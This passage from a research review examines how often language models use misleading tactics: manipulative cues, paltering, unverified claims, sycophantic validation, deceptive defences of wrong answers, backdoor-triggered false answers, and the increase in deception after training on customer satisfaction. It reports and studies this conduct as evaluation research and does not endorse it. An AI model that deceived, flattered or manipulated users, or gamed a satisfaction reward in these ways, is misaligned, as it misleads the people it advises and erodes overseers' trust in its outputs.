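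These rates come from conversations with 2,385 people about nine public policies, such as police use of facial recognition. They apply only to public policy, because the researchers validated the coder only on that subject. The rates could differ for advice on funds or supplements. For instance, the researchers suspect that safety training made the model follow its instructions more closely when discussing health.

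The rates are also per response, so the share of people who saw at least one cue can be higher. If each person had a conversation with five responses, a rate of 8.8% per response means that between 8.8% and 44% of people saw at least one cue, depending on how much the cues clustered in the same conversations. The rates don't measure whether those people were more likely to change their minds.

On clear examples labelled by outside experts, the LLM coder had 94.8% accuracy and 93.8% sensitivity, and 92.8% of its flags were correct. On a harder set, drawn from responses that an earlier version of the coder had flagged, it matched human raters only 57.3% of the time. When experts reviewed a few of these hard cases, they agreed only slightly with the coder (alpha = 0.15) and no better than chance with the lay raters (−0.046). Real conversations contain an unknown mixture of clear and hard cases,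 so we can't tell from either accuracy figure how far off the 8.8% might be.

### Scenarios with a conflict of interest

BullshitEval, the test by Liang and colleagues, builds a conflict of interest into many of its 100 assistant roles. The four versions of each role's background information differ in what they reveal. One mentions a strength, another mentions a weakness, a third leaves an important feature unspecified, and the last gives no background at all. For each version, a simulated user asks the same six questions:

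- a request for an overview
- a question about features or benefits
- a question about a possible weakness
- a request for a recommendation
- a question about something the background doesn't mention
- a leading question that invites the assistant to agree

Each question accounts for a sixth of the 2,400 scenarios, regardless of how often real customers ask it. If models use more misleading tactics in reply to leading questions, and customers rarely ask such questions, the overall rate will overstate how often these tactics appear in ordinary shopping advice.

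Sales roles are likely to raise the rates further. One prompt describes the assistant as a car salesperson "trying to sell a red car" with a misfiring engine, which gives the model a reason to praise the car and play down the defect. An assistant inspecting the same car for a buyer would need to report the defect and would have no reason to call the colour "eye-catching".

The prompts also contain few facts. The one for the home automation device mentioned only automation functions and connectivity issues, and GPT-4o-mini's answer added voice control, energy monitoring, an intuitive app and customisable alerts. A full specification would leave fewer features to invent, so some of the unverified claims in BullshitEval probably result from requesting a sales pitch while supplying so little information.

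Liang and colleagues tested a stronger conflict of interest with a principal-agent prompt, in which the assistant also serves a company. For GPT-4o-mini, this raised the share of answers with unverified claims by about 26 percentage points, empty rhetoric by 16 and paltering by 10. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the share with unverified claims rose by about 27 points. The comparison supports the idea that conflicting interests encourage misleading tactics, but it doesn't show how much the sales roles contribute by themselves. Researchers could test that by having a neutral adviser present the same products.

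*The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) makes the conflict easier to isolate. Jiang, Li and colleagues first recorded which of two options each model recommended when it had no goal, then told it to promote the other one. In one scenario, an airline customer with very little money asks whether to accept a $150 voucher or a $420 refund. Without a goal, the assistant recommended the refund in all 20 trials. When told to promote the voucher, it recommended the voucher and cited the customer's tight finances as the reason.

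The full study covered 540 scenarios and 15 models, with 619,600 replies. The table gives the results for the nine open models.

| Company's instruction to the assistant | Replies that pushed the company's option |
|---|---|
| None | 13.9% |
| Promote the option, but hide the goal and sound neutral | 26.2% |
| Promote the option | 54.1% |
| Promote the option because company policy requires it | 62.5% |
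| Promote the option to earn points, and consider what the customer wants and fears | 69.3% |

Even without a goal, models sometimes pushed the option they had usually advised against, so the plain instruction to promote it accounts for about 40 of the 54 percentage points. The choice of models mattered at least as much as the instruction. GPT-6.1-sol pushed the company's option in at most 2.1% of replies under any instruction, while the three Gemini models did so in 86.5% to 91.4% of replies under the plain instruction.

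A reply can push an option honestly, so Jiang and colleagues also counted replies that used a customer's personal circumstances as a reason or as pressure to accept. They compared customers who said money was extremely tight with otherwise identical customers who said it was not an issue. In the open models, the plain instruction raised this kind of exploitation by 10.4 points more for the customers who were short of money than for the others.

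In every scenario, the company wanted the option that the model had advised against, so these rates don't apply to companies whose product the model would have recommended anyway. The questions were also invented, written in English and limited to two options, and the study looked only at single replies, whereas a real customer can ask follow-up questions.

### Simulated ordinary conversations

To study many more conversations, Akbulut and colleagues had a language model play the person talking to Gemini. The simulated people had either high or low expertise and either accepted advice readily or resisted it. The researchers also added a condition in which Gemini's only task was to help the person reach a decision.

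| Gemini's instructions | Real people | Simulated people |
|---|---|---|
| Pursue a hidden goal using manipulative cues | 30.3% | 64.5% |
| Pursue a hidden goal | 8.8% | 22.3% |
| Help the person decide | Not tested | 1.9% |

Both rates that can be compared were more than twice as high with simulated people as with real ones. The researchers think this is probably because real and simulated people behave differently. They also note that they could give Gemini more aggressive instructions when no real participants were at risk, which may explain part of the gap. The relative effect of asking for manipulation was more stable, multiplying the rate by 3.4 with real people and by 2.9 with simulated ones. Simulations may therefore be better for comparing instructions than for estimating how often real users encounter a tactic.

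Coding errors could account for all of the 1.9% measured in the helpful dialogues. If the published validation figures pool all eight cues, they imply that the coder wrongly flagged about 4.6% of the clear examples that did not contain the cue. Its false-flag rate must have been lower in the helpful dialogues, because it flagged only 1.9% of those responses in total, but nobody knows how many of those flags were correct. Doubt in environment was more prominent in these dialogues than in the other conditions. An honest discussion of public broadcasting, for example, might mention evidence of media bias, which a coder could mistake for an attempt to undermine trust.

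Poungpeth and colleagues found a persuasion technique in nearly every model turn of their simulated everyday conversations, but their list includes honest techniques, whereas the eight cues are all manipulative. Two rates are therefore not comparable just because both samples are described as "ordinary conversations".

### Records of real use

Only records of real conversations can show how often a behaviour occurs in practice. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations that took place between 12 and 19 December 2025 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer chat service. Two of the paper's four authors worked at Anthropic.

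To protect users' privacy, language models did the coding. Claude Haiku 4.5 first removed conversations with little relevance to the study, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user had malicious aims. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on seven scales. Three of the scales concern what the researchers call disempowerment potential:

- **Reality distortion:** the conversation could give the user false beliefs. A severe case is an assistant confirming a user's delusion about a government plot.
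- **Value judgment distortion:** the user hands moral judgments to the assistant, such as whether they are a good person.
- **Action distortion:** the user hands over personal decisions or actions, such as what to write to a partner.

The other four scales record conditions that may increase the risk: treating the assistant as an authority, emotional attachment to it, dependence on it, and the user's vulnerability.

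Severe reality distortion potential appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The severe rates for value judgment and action distortion were lower, but above one in 10,000. Severe user vulnerability was more common, at about one in 300. These are shares of conversations, so they don't show what proportion of users were affected.

The rates also depend on what people use the service for. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, compared with under 1% of those about software development. Software development made up about 40% of use, so a service with the same model but fewer programmers would probably have a higher overall rate.

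None of these figures measures how often a rhetorical tactic occurs. Vulnerability describes the user, and action distortion can occur when an assistant writes a message the user asked for. Reality distortion comes closest, because its severe level includes fabrication and its mild level includes sycophancy. But an answer can use weasel words or misleading statistics without reaching the severe level, so a severe rate below one in 1,000 doesn't mean misleading tactics are equally rare.

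In conversations with moderate or severe reality distortion potential, Sharma and colleagues found that the most common mechanism was sycophantic validation, followed by false precision about things nobody could know. Outright fabrication was less common. The coder had already flagged these conversations for their possible effect, so the results can't show how often Claude flatters users in general.

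The severe rates also depend heavily on where the coder draws the line between moderate and severe. In validation, more than 95% of the coder's ratings were within one level of a human rating. This test is lenient, because a coder could rate every moderate case as severe and still pass, which would greatly inflate the severe rate.

Claude.ai keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so the researchers used a different sample to study changes over time. It consisted of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down, sampled by month from late 2024 to late 2025. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose, with a sharp increase around June 2025. It also rose within the highest-risk subjects, so a shift towards those subjects can't explain the whole increase.

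The increase came at about the same time as the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it continued over several months, and the mix of users who chose to rate conversations may also have changed. If better models made fewer ordinary mistakes for users to complain about, for example, personal conversations would make up more of the ratings even if they had not become more common. The trend is therefore weak evidence about Claude.ai conversations as a whole.

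In the same sample, users approved of interactions with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions more often than average. Approval was also above average when users showed signs of having adopted a false belief, but well below average when they had acted on the assistant's advice, which they often regretted. This suggests people don't always notice or object to distortion at the time. It doesn't show that they preferred the distortion itself, because nobody knows how they would have rated a more careful answer to the same message.

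### How to sample a rare tactic

Suppose a tactic appears in one of every 1,000 answers. The probability that a random sample of *n* answers contains no cases is 0.999ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one, this probability must be no more than 5%:

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.999) ≈ 2,995

A researcher therefore needs about 3,000 random answers and a coder that can recognise the tactic. A random sample of 2,400, the size of BullshitEval, would have a 9% chance of containing no cases. The answers should also come from different conversations, because answers from the same conversation tend to be similar and so provide less information.

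One case shows that the tactic exists but is weak evidence of how common it is. Even if the sample of 3,000 contained the expected three cases, the 95% interval for the prevalence would run from about 0.02% to 0.29%. Estimating the prevalence to within a fifth of its value would take roughly 96,000 random answers.

**Stratified sampling.** In stratified sampling, researchers divide the collection into groups, sample each one separately, and weight the results by the groups' sizes. Suppose 5% of conversations are about relationships and contain a tactic 2% of the time, while the other 95% contain it 0.1% of the time. A sample of 1,000 from each group would have about 21 cases among 2,000 conversations, an unweighted rate of 1.05%. Weighting gives the correct overall prevalence:

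0.05 × 2% + 0.95 × 0.1% = 0.195%

This sample gives a much better estimate for relationship conversations than a simple random sample of 2,000, which would include only about 100 of them. But it barely improves the overall estimate, which has a margin of error of about 0.19 percentage points with either design. This is because nearly half of all cases are in the larger group, and the researchers would expect only one of those cases to appear in their sample.

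**Risk-weighted sampling.** Researchers can find more cases by using a program to score every answer for risk and giving high-scoring answers a greater chance of selection. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how the image-sharing site Pinterest does this to estimate what share of views go to content that breaks its rules. To undo the deliberate imbalance, they divide each sampled item's contribution by its probability of selection. If every answer counts equally, the estimate is

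prevalence = Σ(yᵢ / πᵢ) / Σ(1 / πᵢ)

Here yᵢ is 1 if sampled answer *i* contains the tactic and 0 otherwise, and πᵢ is the answer's probability of selection.

Suppose 100 of 100,000 answers contain a tactic. A program rates 2,000 answers as high-risk, including 80 of the 100 that contain the tactic. Researchers then select half of the high-risk answers and 1% of the rest.

| | High-risk answers | Other answers |
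|---|---|---|
| Total | 2,000 | 98,000 |
| Containing the tactic | 80 | 20 |
| Chance of selection | 50% | 1% |
| Expected sample | 1,000 | 980 |
| Expected cases in the sample | 40 | 0.2 |
| Weight for each case | 2 | 100 |

The sample would contain about 40 cases, compared with two in a random sample of the same size, and its unweighted rate would be about 2%. With the weights, the expected number of cases is 40 × 2 + 0.2 × 100 = 100, which gives the correct prevalence of 0.1%.

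Individual estimates can still be far off. About 82% of such samples contain no case from the low-risk group and give an estimate of around 0.08%. When a sample does contain one, it counts as 100 cases and raises the estimate to about 0.18%. Although this method finds 20 times as many cases as a simple random sample, its typical error is only about a third smaller.

Pinterest's results show a similar limit. Sampling by risk scores as well as views produced samples with 6 to 11 times the share of rule-breaking items that sampling by views alone did. In a simulation, moderate use of the scores narrowed the interval by about 46%. Much heavier use made the interval 2.9 times as wide as moderate use did, because a few low-scoring items then had very large weights.

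A poor risk score mainly makes the estimate less precise, provided every answer has some chance of selection. When Dobi and colleagues made the scores much less informative, the interval widened by 63% but the average estimate barely changed. Answers with no chance of selection are a more serious problem because weighting can't recover them. The first step in Sharma and colleagues' pipeline kept almost 90% of conversations rated moderate or severe and discarded the rest. If it lost severe cases at the same rate, and the later coding was accurate, the rate of severe reality distortion potential would be closer to 0.084% than 0.076%. Researchers could estimate what the screening missed by coding a small random sample of the discarded conversations.

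## Do wrong answers use different tactics from correct ones?

Language models that argue for a wrong answer calculate less often and grant the other person's point more often than models that argue for a correct one. Both differences are modest. The differences are much larger for the labels that mark false and misleading statements, but coders usually have to know the correct answer to apply those labels. Most of the evidence comes from models that researchers told to mislead people, so it may not apply to ordinary mistakes.

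### The same models on both sides

In the four experiments by Jones and colleagues, each person discussed five questions with an adviser, spending up to five minutes on each question. The researchers told the adviser which answer to defend, so the same model argued for correct answers in some conversations and wrong ones in others. The adviser was GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments, and either GPT-5 or another participant in the fourth. A model was the adviser in 2,949 of the 3,563 conversations, and it was assigned a wrong answer in about half of those 2,949.

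Ten of the scheme's 14 features describe the adviser, and four describe the other person, such as whether they disagreed. Two researchers chose the 14 features by testing a longer list of strategies on 141 conversations. Their agreement (kappa) was between 0.48 and 0.86 for every feature except misleading statements, where it was 0.36. GPT-5.5 then coded the whole collection and agreed with the two researchers about as well as they agreed with each other.

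These agreement figures are probably a little too high, because the researchers measured agreement on the same conversations they used to decide which strategies to keep and to compare prompts for the LLM coder. Those conversations all came from the third experiment, so nobody measured agreement on arguments by GPT-5 or by people.

The table compares the models' conversations. Percentages marked ≈ are estimates from the published odds ratios and overall frequencies.

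| Feature | Defending a correct answer | Defending a wrong answer | Odds ratio (wrong against correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| False statement | 7% | 94% | – |
| Misleading statement | 5% | 68% | – |
| Acknowledging the other view | ≈51% | ≈63% | 1.68 |
| General principle, such as a scientific law | ≈36% | ≈26% | 0.64 |
| Mathematics | ≈57% | ≈33% | 0.38 |
| Conceding the argument | 0.1% | 8.0% | – |

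The gap in mathematics makes sense, because a sound calculation normally leads to the correct answer. A model defending a wrong answer has to avoid calculating or make an error. In one question, a sourdough starter doubles every day and fills its jar on day 10, and the task is to say when the jar was half full. Models that had to defend the wrong answer, "day 5", conceded in 54% of conversations, and this question accounts for 48% of the models' concessions.

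Acknowledgement may be more common with wrong answers because people who are right tend to make better points, so the model has more to concede.

Part of these gaps could come from the questions. The use of mathematics and principles varied widely between questions. The published odds ratios adjust for the experiment and for initial disagreement, but apparently not for the question. If questions that invite calculation came up more often with a correct assigned answer, the effect of defending a wrong answer would look too large. A smaller problem makes the effect look too weak. Models did not argue for their assigned answer in 5.4% of conversations when it was wrong and 1.5% when it was correct, so the "wrong" group includes some conversations without any real defence of a wrong answer.

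The rates also depend on the model. On the same questions, GPT-5 used misleading statements in 84% of its defences of wrong answers, compared with 66% for GPT-4.5. The 68% in the table is an average that mostly reflects GPT-4.5.

### How people defended the same answers

In the fourth experiment, both models and people acted as advisers and received the same kind of assignment. When the assigned answer was wrong, 96% of the models' conversations and 88% of the people's contained at least one false statement. When the assigned answer was correct, the figures were 4.8% for models and 35% for people.

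Human advisers' false statements in support of correct answers were often inventions, such as "the helium in the balloon makes it defy gravity". It is unclear whether the advisers believed these claims or made them up to strengthen their case. They were no more likely to make false statements on difficult questions or on questions they had first answered wrongly. People used mathematics far less than models did (13% of conversations against 59%), so they may have used an invented fact where a model would have calculated.

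A false statement is therefore a better sign of a wrong conclusion when it comes from one of these models than from a person. If half of all assigned answers are wrong, an adviser who makes a false statement in a conversation has a 95% chance of defending a wrong answer if it is a model and a 72% chance if it is a person. The comparison may be slightly unfair to people, since the researchers developed their categories on models' conversations and could have missed tactics that only people use.

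### How often a label occurs, and what it signals

The share of wrong answers that contain a tactic is different from the share of answers with that tactic that are wrong. The second figure also depends on how common wrong answers are. Let *w* be the share of answers that are wrong, *a* the rate of the label among wrong answers, and *b* its rate among correct ones. Then

P(wrong | label) = wa / (wa + (1 − w)b)

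Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong. At the rates for misleading statements, a coder would label 68 of the 100 wrong answers and 45 of the 900 correct ones. The chance that a labelled answer is wrong is therefore 68 / 113, or 60%. If the model uses the tactic at the same rates in wrong and correct answers as before, this chance rises to 93% when half of the answers are wrong and falls to 12% when only one in 100 is wrong.

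| Label | Chance of a wrong answer if 10% are wrong | If 50% are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading statement | 60% | 93% |
| Acknowledging the other view | ≈12% | ≈56% |
| General principle | ≈8% | ≈42% |
| Mathematics | ≈6% | ≈37% |

Nearly two-thirds of the defences of wrong answers acknowledge the other view, but this is also common in defences of correct answers. An answer defended this way therefore has about a 12% chance of being wrong, compared with 10% for answers overall. Combining several weak signs helps a little. If the features were independent, an answer whose defence acknowledges the other view and uses neither mathematics nor a general principle would have about a 20% chance of being wrong.

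Misleading statements seem to be a much better sign that an answer is wrong, but the label is partly circular. Under the coder's instructions, the same behaviour can receive different labels depending on whether the answer is correct.

| What the adviser does | Label if the answer is correct | Label if the answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats its assigned answer | None | False statement |
| Urges the person to pick it ("You should pick B!") | None | Misleading statement |
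| Names a real principle, such as inertia, to support it | General principle | General principle and misleading statement |

Only a reader who already knows the answer can apply the labels in the last column, and that reader doesn't need them. Much of the gap between 94% and 7% for false statements is also nearly automatic, because a model that states a wrong answer has already made a false statement. In this scheme, the labels that best separate wrong answers from correct ones require knowing the answer, and most of the labels that don't require it separate them poorly.

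Concession is an exception. Anyone can see an adviser give up, and in these experiments 118 of the 119 concessions by models came while they were defending a wrong answer. But models conceded in only 8% of those defences, and the pattern probably wouldn't hold in ordinary use. The researchers had told the models never to change their position. An ordinary assistant has no such instruction and may abandon a correct answer just because the user objects.

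### Instructed falsehoods and ordinary mistakes

The main limit of these figures is that the models were following instructions. The published prompt gave the model permission to lie and stated that it didn't matter whether the answer was correct. The models would have answered most of these questions correctly if asked directly. A model that is wrong by mistake, for example because it has learned that antibiotics shorten colds, will probably present its claim much as it presents true ones, with the same calculations, principles and courtesies.

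The instruction could also explain why advisers rarely paltered, that is, misled with true statements while avoiding outright falsehoods. Jones and colleagues had wondered whether they would, but only 51 of the 3,563 conversations (1.4%) contained misleading statements without false ones. An adviser with permission to lie has little reason to avoid false statements. The definitions matter too, because a conversation could fall into this category only if the adviser never plainly stated its wrong answer. The result is therefore weak evidence about a sales assistant that has to stay within the literal truth.

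GPT-5 made a few false statements while defending correct answers. These are the closest thing to ordinary mistakes in this collection, since nobody had asked for them and they didn't help the argument. Nearly half involved a miscalculation of Mount Everest's height on an Earth the size of a billiard ball. Twenty-three conversations are too few to establish a pattern, but they show why a reader shouldn't treat arithmetic as a sign of accuracy, even though calculations were more common in defences of correct answers.

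### Hedging and confidence

Words such as "maybe" and "definitely" are attractive as possible warning signs of a wrong answer because a coder can count them without knowing the correct one. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) had a suitable design for testing them. In its main experiment, 1,242 people took part in a quiz, some as quiz takers and others as paid persuaders. Each quiz taker who had an adviser chatted with either a person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, a random draw decided whether the adviser should steer the quiz taker towards the correct answer or the wrong one.

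People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% of answers right. Claude raised accuracy to 82.4% when it argued for correct answers and lowered it to 55.1% when it argued for wrong ones. These shifts, of 12 and 15 percentage points, did not differ significantly. Quiz takers followed truthful advice more often overall, but this is little evidence that they noticed a difference in how Claude argued, since they already knew most of the answers.

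Liu and colleagues counted hedges and maximisers (words such as "absolutely" and "completely"), but compared them only between models and people. People hedged about 40% more often, and the models used more maximisers. This comparison can't show whether a model's wording changes when it argues for something false. The published examples suggest it may not change much. Claude correctly told one quiz taker that the painting was "definitely The Scream". In a follow-up experiment, DeepSeek v3 told another to "definitely go with false" when the answer was true.

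The examples also show two models defending the same wrong answer with different tactics. The quiz gave Luther as the first name of the man who began the Reformation in Germany, but his first name was Martin. Claude invented monastery records that listed him as "Brother Luther". DeepSeek talked about Martin Luther nailing his theses to the church door, a familiar story that has no bearing on which name came first. A coder could catch DeepSeek's tactic by reading the question closely, but would have to check whether the records exist to catch Claude's.

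*RogueAI* (2026) compares truthful and deceptive wording by the same kind of speaker. In an Italian-language game, players questioned agents that had a truthful or deceptive role. Across 2,269 answers from 415 sessions, the deceptive agents wrote shorter answers, hedged more, and asked the player three times as many questions (0.36 per answer against 0.12). Length can't explain the extra hedging, because shorter answers have less room for it. If 10% of answers were deceptive and no answer contained more than one question, an answer containing a question would have a 25% chance of being deceptive.

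That is a stronger sign than acknowledgement, but it probably results from the game's setup. Deflecting can help an agent under interrogation, but an adviser with five minutes to win someone over has no time for it. The hedge count also relied on matching 19 fixed expressions, such as *forse* ("perhaps"), so it didn't measure whether the doubt was justified.

Research on people gives similar reasons for caution. *When lies are mostly truthful* (2025) compared truthful accounts with accounts that contained some lies, and found differences that were often subtle and depended on the event described. In one set of measures, only word and syllable counts differed overall, possibly because the instructions encouraged people to add details when deceiving. Studies of models have the same weakness whenever the prompt that requests a falsehood also affects the style.

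### Confidence in an answer and willingness to defend it

Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026), in *Confidently Deceptive*, varied the style and the content of the prompt separately. They asked three open models for correct answers, plainly or persuasively worded, and for false answers that were plain, honest-seeming or as certain as possible. With each answer, the model also rated how likely the answer was to be true (reported belief) and how firmly it could defend the answer if challenged (commitment). The researchers converted both ratings to a scale from 0.05 to 0.95.

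When the prompt asked for a plain or honest-seeming falsehood, average belief (the model's own rating of the answer's truth) was near the bottom of the scale, at roughly 0.05 to 0.12, while average commitment was 0.21 to 0.52. Asking for maximum certainty widened the gap. In one test, Qwen3-32B's commitment rose from 0.44 to 0.85, while its reported belief fell slightly from 0.07 to 0.05. In a separate blind test, reported commitment also tracked how confident the answers sounded to readers. A prompt can therefore easily make a false answer sound more confident with little change in the model's reported belief.

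The more relevant results come from test scenarios that put the model under pressure, for example through conflicting motives, but didn't ask it to deceive. GPT-5-Nano, as the coder, flagged 8% to 57% of the answers as deceptive, depending on the model and the set of scenarios. For Qwen and GLM-4.7-Flash, belief was much lower in the flagged answers than in the others (by 0.22 to 0.49), while commitment was only slightly to moderately lower (by 0.02 to 0.18).

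Low reported belief was therefore a better warning sign than low commitment. For Qwen, the chance that a randomly chosen deceptive answer had lower reported belief than a randomly chosen unflagged one was 86% to 88%, where 50% would be no better than guessing. For commitment, the chance was 72% to 73%. But a reader can see only how firmly the model presents its answer, and would have to ask the model separately for its belief rating.

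The coder saw the correct answer and the model's reasoning, and its instructions excluded ordinary errors from the deceptive group. Honest mistakes would therefore be grouped with correct answers as "not deceptive", so the comparison is still not between wrong and correct answers. The method might detect a model whose answer contradicts its own ratings but miss one that is simply wrong.

### Errors without an instruction to mislead

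Asad and colleagues came closer to that second case by testing models with a backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour that training has tied to a trigger. These models answered yes-or-no questions correctly but gave the wrong answer when the message contained an irrelevant detail, such as a woman's name, even though the prompt didn't ask for a falsehood.

Some of the resulting wrong answers looked just like correct ones. When the trigger was a woman's name, a Gemma model and a Qwen model gave their false answers average belief ratings of 0.84 and 0.87, and commitment ratings were also high. For that Qwen model, neither the two ratings nor the probabilities of the words it produced separated wrong answers from correct ones much better than chance. Other combinations of model and trigger gave different results, so this isn't a general rule. Deliberately training a model to give false answers also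 differs from the usual causes of error. Still, the results show that a wrong answer can lack the signs of doubt that accompany an instructed lie.

Richardson, Kearns and colleagues (2026), in *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning*, studied errors that nobody had instructed or trained the models to make. They gave 383 logic problems to 38 models and checked whether the wrong answers matched those people tend to give. They predicted these answers using the erotetic theory of reasoning, which holds, roughly, that people treat one premise as a question and often too quickly take the next as its answer.

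An invented example shows the kind of mistake. The first premise is that either the doctor prescribed an antibiotic and ordered a blood test, or the nurse phoned the patient. The second is that the doctor prescribed an antibiotic. Many people would conclude that the doctor ordered a blood test, because the second premise seems to confirm the first option. But the nurse may have phoned, and the doctor may have prescribed the drug without ordering a test.

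Models with higher ratings on Chatbot Arena made a larger share of their errors in this human-like way (correlation 0.36, p = 0.03), although they were no more accurate on these problems overall. The correlation is modest, so a model's rating only weakly predicts what share of its errors are human-like. Reversing the order of the premises, which doesn't change the logical content, significantly reduced the fallacies for many models, as it does for people.

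These results describe the kinds of errors models make but don't compare them with correct answers. A correct answer can't receive the fallacy label here, because the fallacy is what makes an answer wrong. The finding could still matter, because readers tempted by the same inference are less likely to notice the error. To find out which tactics accompany ordinary mistakes, researchers could have models answer questions without instructions to persuade, have coders label the tactics without seeing the answer key, and then sort the answers into right and wrong.

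## Does training on human preferences change which tactics appear?

Training on human preferences can change which tactics appear, but how much depends heavily on what the training rewards. When researchers rewarded a shopping assistant for satisfying its customers, half-truths and unsupported claims became far more common. In more ordinary training, the measured changes are small and are sometimes decreases, and much of the tendency to agree with users is already present after supervised fine-tuning. The models compared before and after training had only about 3 to 8 billion parameters, so these results don't show what happens in the largest assistants.

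### Wrong answers that people accepted more often

Wen and colleagues provided the early evidence in 2024. They compared a model after supervised fine-tuning with the same model after reinforcement learning, which isolates the effect of reinforcement learning.

In the main task, the model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question, and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators with access to the passage had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In a second task, ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to check whether a program was correct, and could run their own tests. Each task used 250 questions.

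| Task | What the training rewarded | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | A reward model trained on people's judgments of similar arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading | A reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | Passing the two simplest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

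An error rate of 58.5% on a question with two options is worse than chance. The last column covers only questions that both versions got wrong, so the rise doesn't come from a change in which questions the model missed. The programming reward was a stand-in for human approval, chosen because the students usually wrote two or three simple tests and trusted the result.

Wen and colleagues then read the arguments and the evaluators' comments to see why people had been fooled. The model trained with reinforcement learning invented statistics and supported wrong answers with fragments picked from the passage. Its causal fallacies were subtler than the earlier version's, and it argued consistently, whereas the earlier version sometimes began by defending one option and ended by defending the other.

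They described these patterns from examples and did not count them. Both versions tended to invent evidence, so a coder who marked fabrication only as present or absent might have found no change. That coding would miss that the earlier version's inventions were sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant, while the later version's were convincing.

The experiment also has a serious weakness. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll inspected its code and found that the training had cut the passages to fewer than 500 tokens. They estimate that 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from the remaining text, so the model could only guess at them. The reward models never saw the passage, so they could judge only whether an argument sounded good. When the researchers repeated the training with the Chatbot Arena reward model,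 the trained model answered about 98% of the questions with the same letter.

They then switched to a newer Llama model, restored the full passages for both the model and the reward model, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas the original experiment had found no improvement. The original study's first author told them that the reward model had not been given the passage, to match how human judges had worked in earlier research, but the published paper doesn't mention it.

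Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluation, so nobody knows whether the corrected model's remaining errors would still persuade people. Wen and colleagues' original result still shows what happens when the reward can't detect errors. Their own check supports this, since the model's wrong answers misled people far less often when they rewarded actual correctness. We can't tell from this experiment how often the reward in ordinary preference training similarly fails to detect errors.

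### A shopping assistant before and after training

Liang and colleagues counted an assistant's claims about products in a simulated shop called Marketplace, using Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b. A customer who can see only the prices asks the assistant which of three products has a particular feature. For the cheapest product in each of 1,200 scenarios, the researchers wrote three versions of the assistant's private data, in which the feature was present, absent or not specified. An LLM coder then recorded whether the assistant told the customer that the product had the feature.

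| What the data said about the feature | Llama-3-8b claimed it was present | Llama-2-7b claimed it was present |
|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5% → 97.8% | 76.5% → 94.5% |
| Not specified | 20.9% → 84.5% | 22.3% → 79.1% |
| Absent | 11.8% → 67.9% | 18.8% → 70.9% |

After training, both models gave positive answers in almost every case. The three versions of the data were equally common, so the table also shows how reliable a positive answer was for a customer. The data supported 73% of Llama-3-8b's positive claims before training (87.5 out of 87.5 + 20.9 + 11.8) and 39% afterwards.

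Liang and colleagues conclude that training increased deception more when the feature was unspecified than when it was absent. This is true in percentage points (a rise of 64, compared with 56) and in odds, the measure they tested. The order reverses in relative terms, because the rate grew almost sixfold for absent features and fourfold for unspecified ones. In both cases the model had the relevant information in its prompt, and the version without this training usually reported it correctly, so the models' small size can't explain the change.

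The Bullshit Index, which compares a model's claims with its answers to direct questions, rose by 0.285. This suggests the trained model could still report the data when asked directly but no longer did so when talking to a customer.

o3-mini, the LLM coder that also labelled the other answers, checked answers to three sets of prompts for the four misleading tactics. All four became more frequent in all three sets after training on human preferences.

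| Prompts | Empty rhetoric | Paltering | Weasel words | Unverified claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marketplace | +39.8 | +57.8 | +26.8 | +55.6 |
| BullshitEval | +9.4 | +7.9 | +9.9 | +9.4 |
| Political questions | +6.1 | +4.1 | +9.8 | +4.2 |

The paper gives these increases with a percent sign but doesn't specify whether they are percentage points or relative changes. Percentage points fit the other results much better. The coder's instructions give "stating unconfirmed product features" as an example of an unverified claim, and claims of that kind rose from about a fifth of the relevant answers to more than four-fifths. A relative increase of 55.6% would raise a 20% rate only to 31%.

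If the figures are percentage points, paltering can have occurred in at most 42% of the Marketplace answers before training, since it rose by 58 points. Weasel words could have started as high as 73%, so their increase may have been smaller partly because they had less room to rise. Of the four tactics, paltering rose the most in Marketplace but the least on the political questions, so the experiment doesn't identify one tactic that preference training increases most everywhere.

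On average, the increases in the shop were about five times as large as on BullshitEval, even though BullshitEval is full of sales roles. This is probably because the training rewarded immediate customer satisfaction. A customer who can't check the product data will be happier with "yes" than with "the listing doesn't say", and the model learned to say "yes". After training, more than 80% of its answers earned the top satisfaction rating.

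### What kind of training was this?

The paper calls the untrained versions "base" models, but in the replies it prints, they greet the customer, summarise the product data and offer further help, which a true base model rarely does. Meta also released both Llama models in chat versions that had already been through preference training, and the replies look like they came from those versions. If so, the experiment shows the effect of an extra round of training with a narrow goal on a finished assistant, and gives little evidence about the step from a base model to an assistant.

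The paper also never states whether people or simulated customers supplied the ratings used in training. It refers to "humans" in some places and "evaluators" in others, and leaves the description of the training procedure to an earlier study by the same group. Simulated customers might be easier or harder to please with an unsupported claim than real ones, so the size of the effect could depend on which were used.

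The two Llama models gave very similar results, so a fluke is unlikely. But both were trained with the same reward on the same kind of task, so the results cover only one training recipe. Chandna and colleagues distinguish standard preference training, which relies on annotators, from training on users' reactions, which they note has already led production systems to mislead people. Training in the shop is much closer to the second kind.

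### Could longer answers or a changing coder explain the increases?

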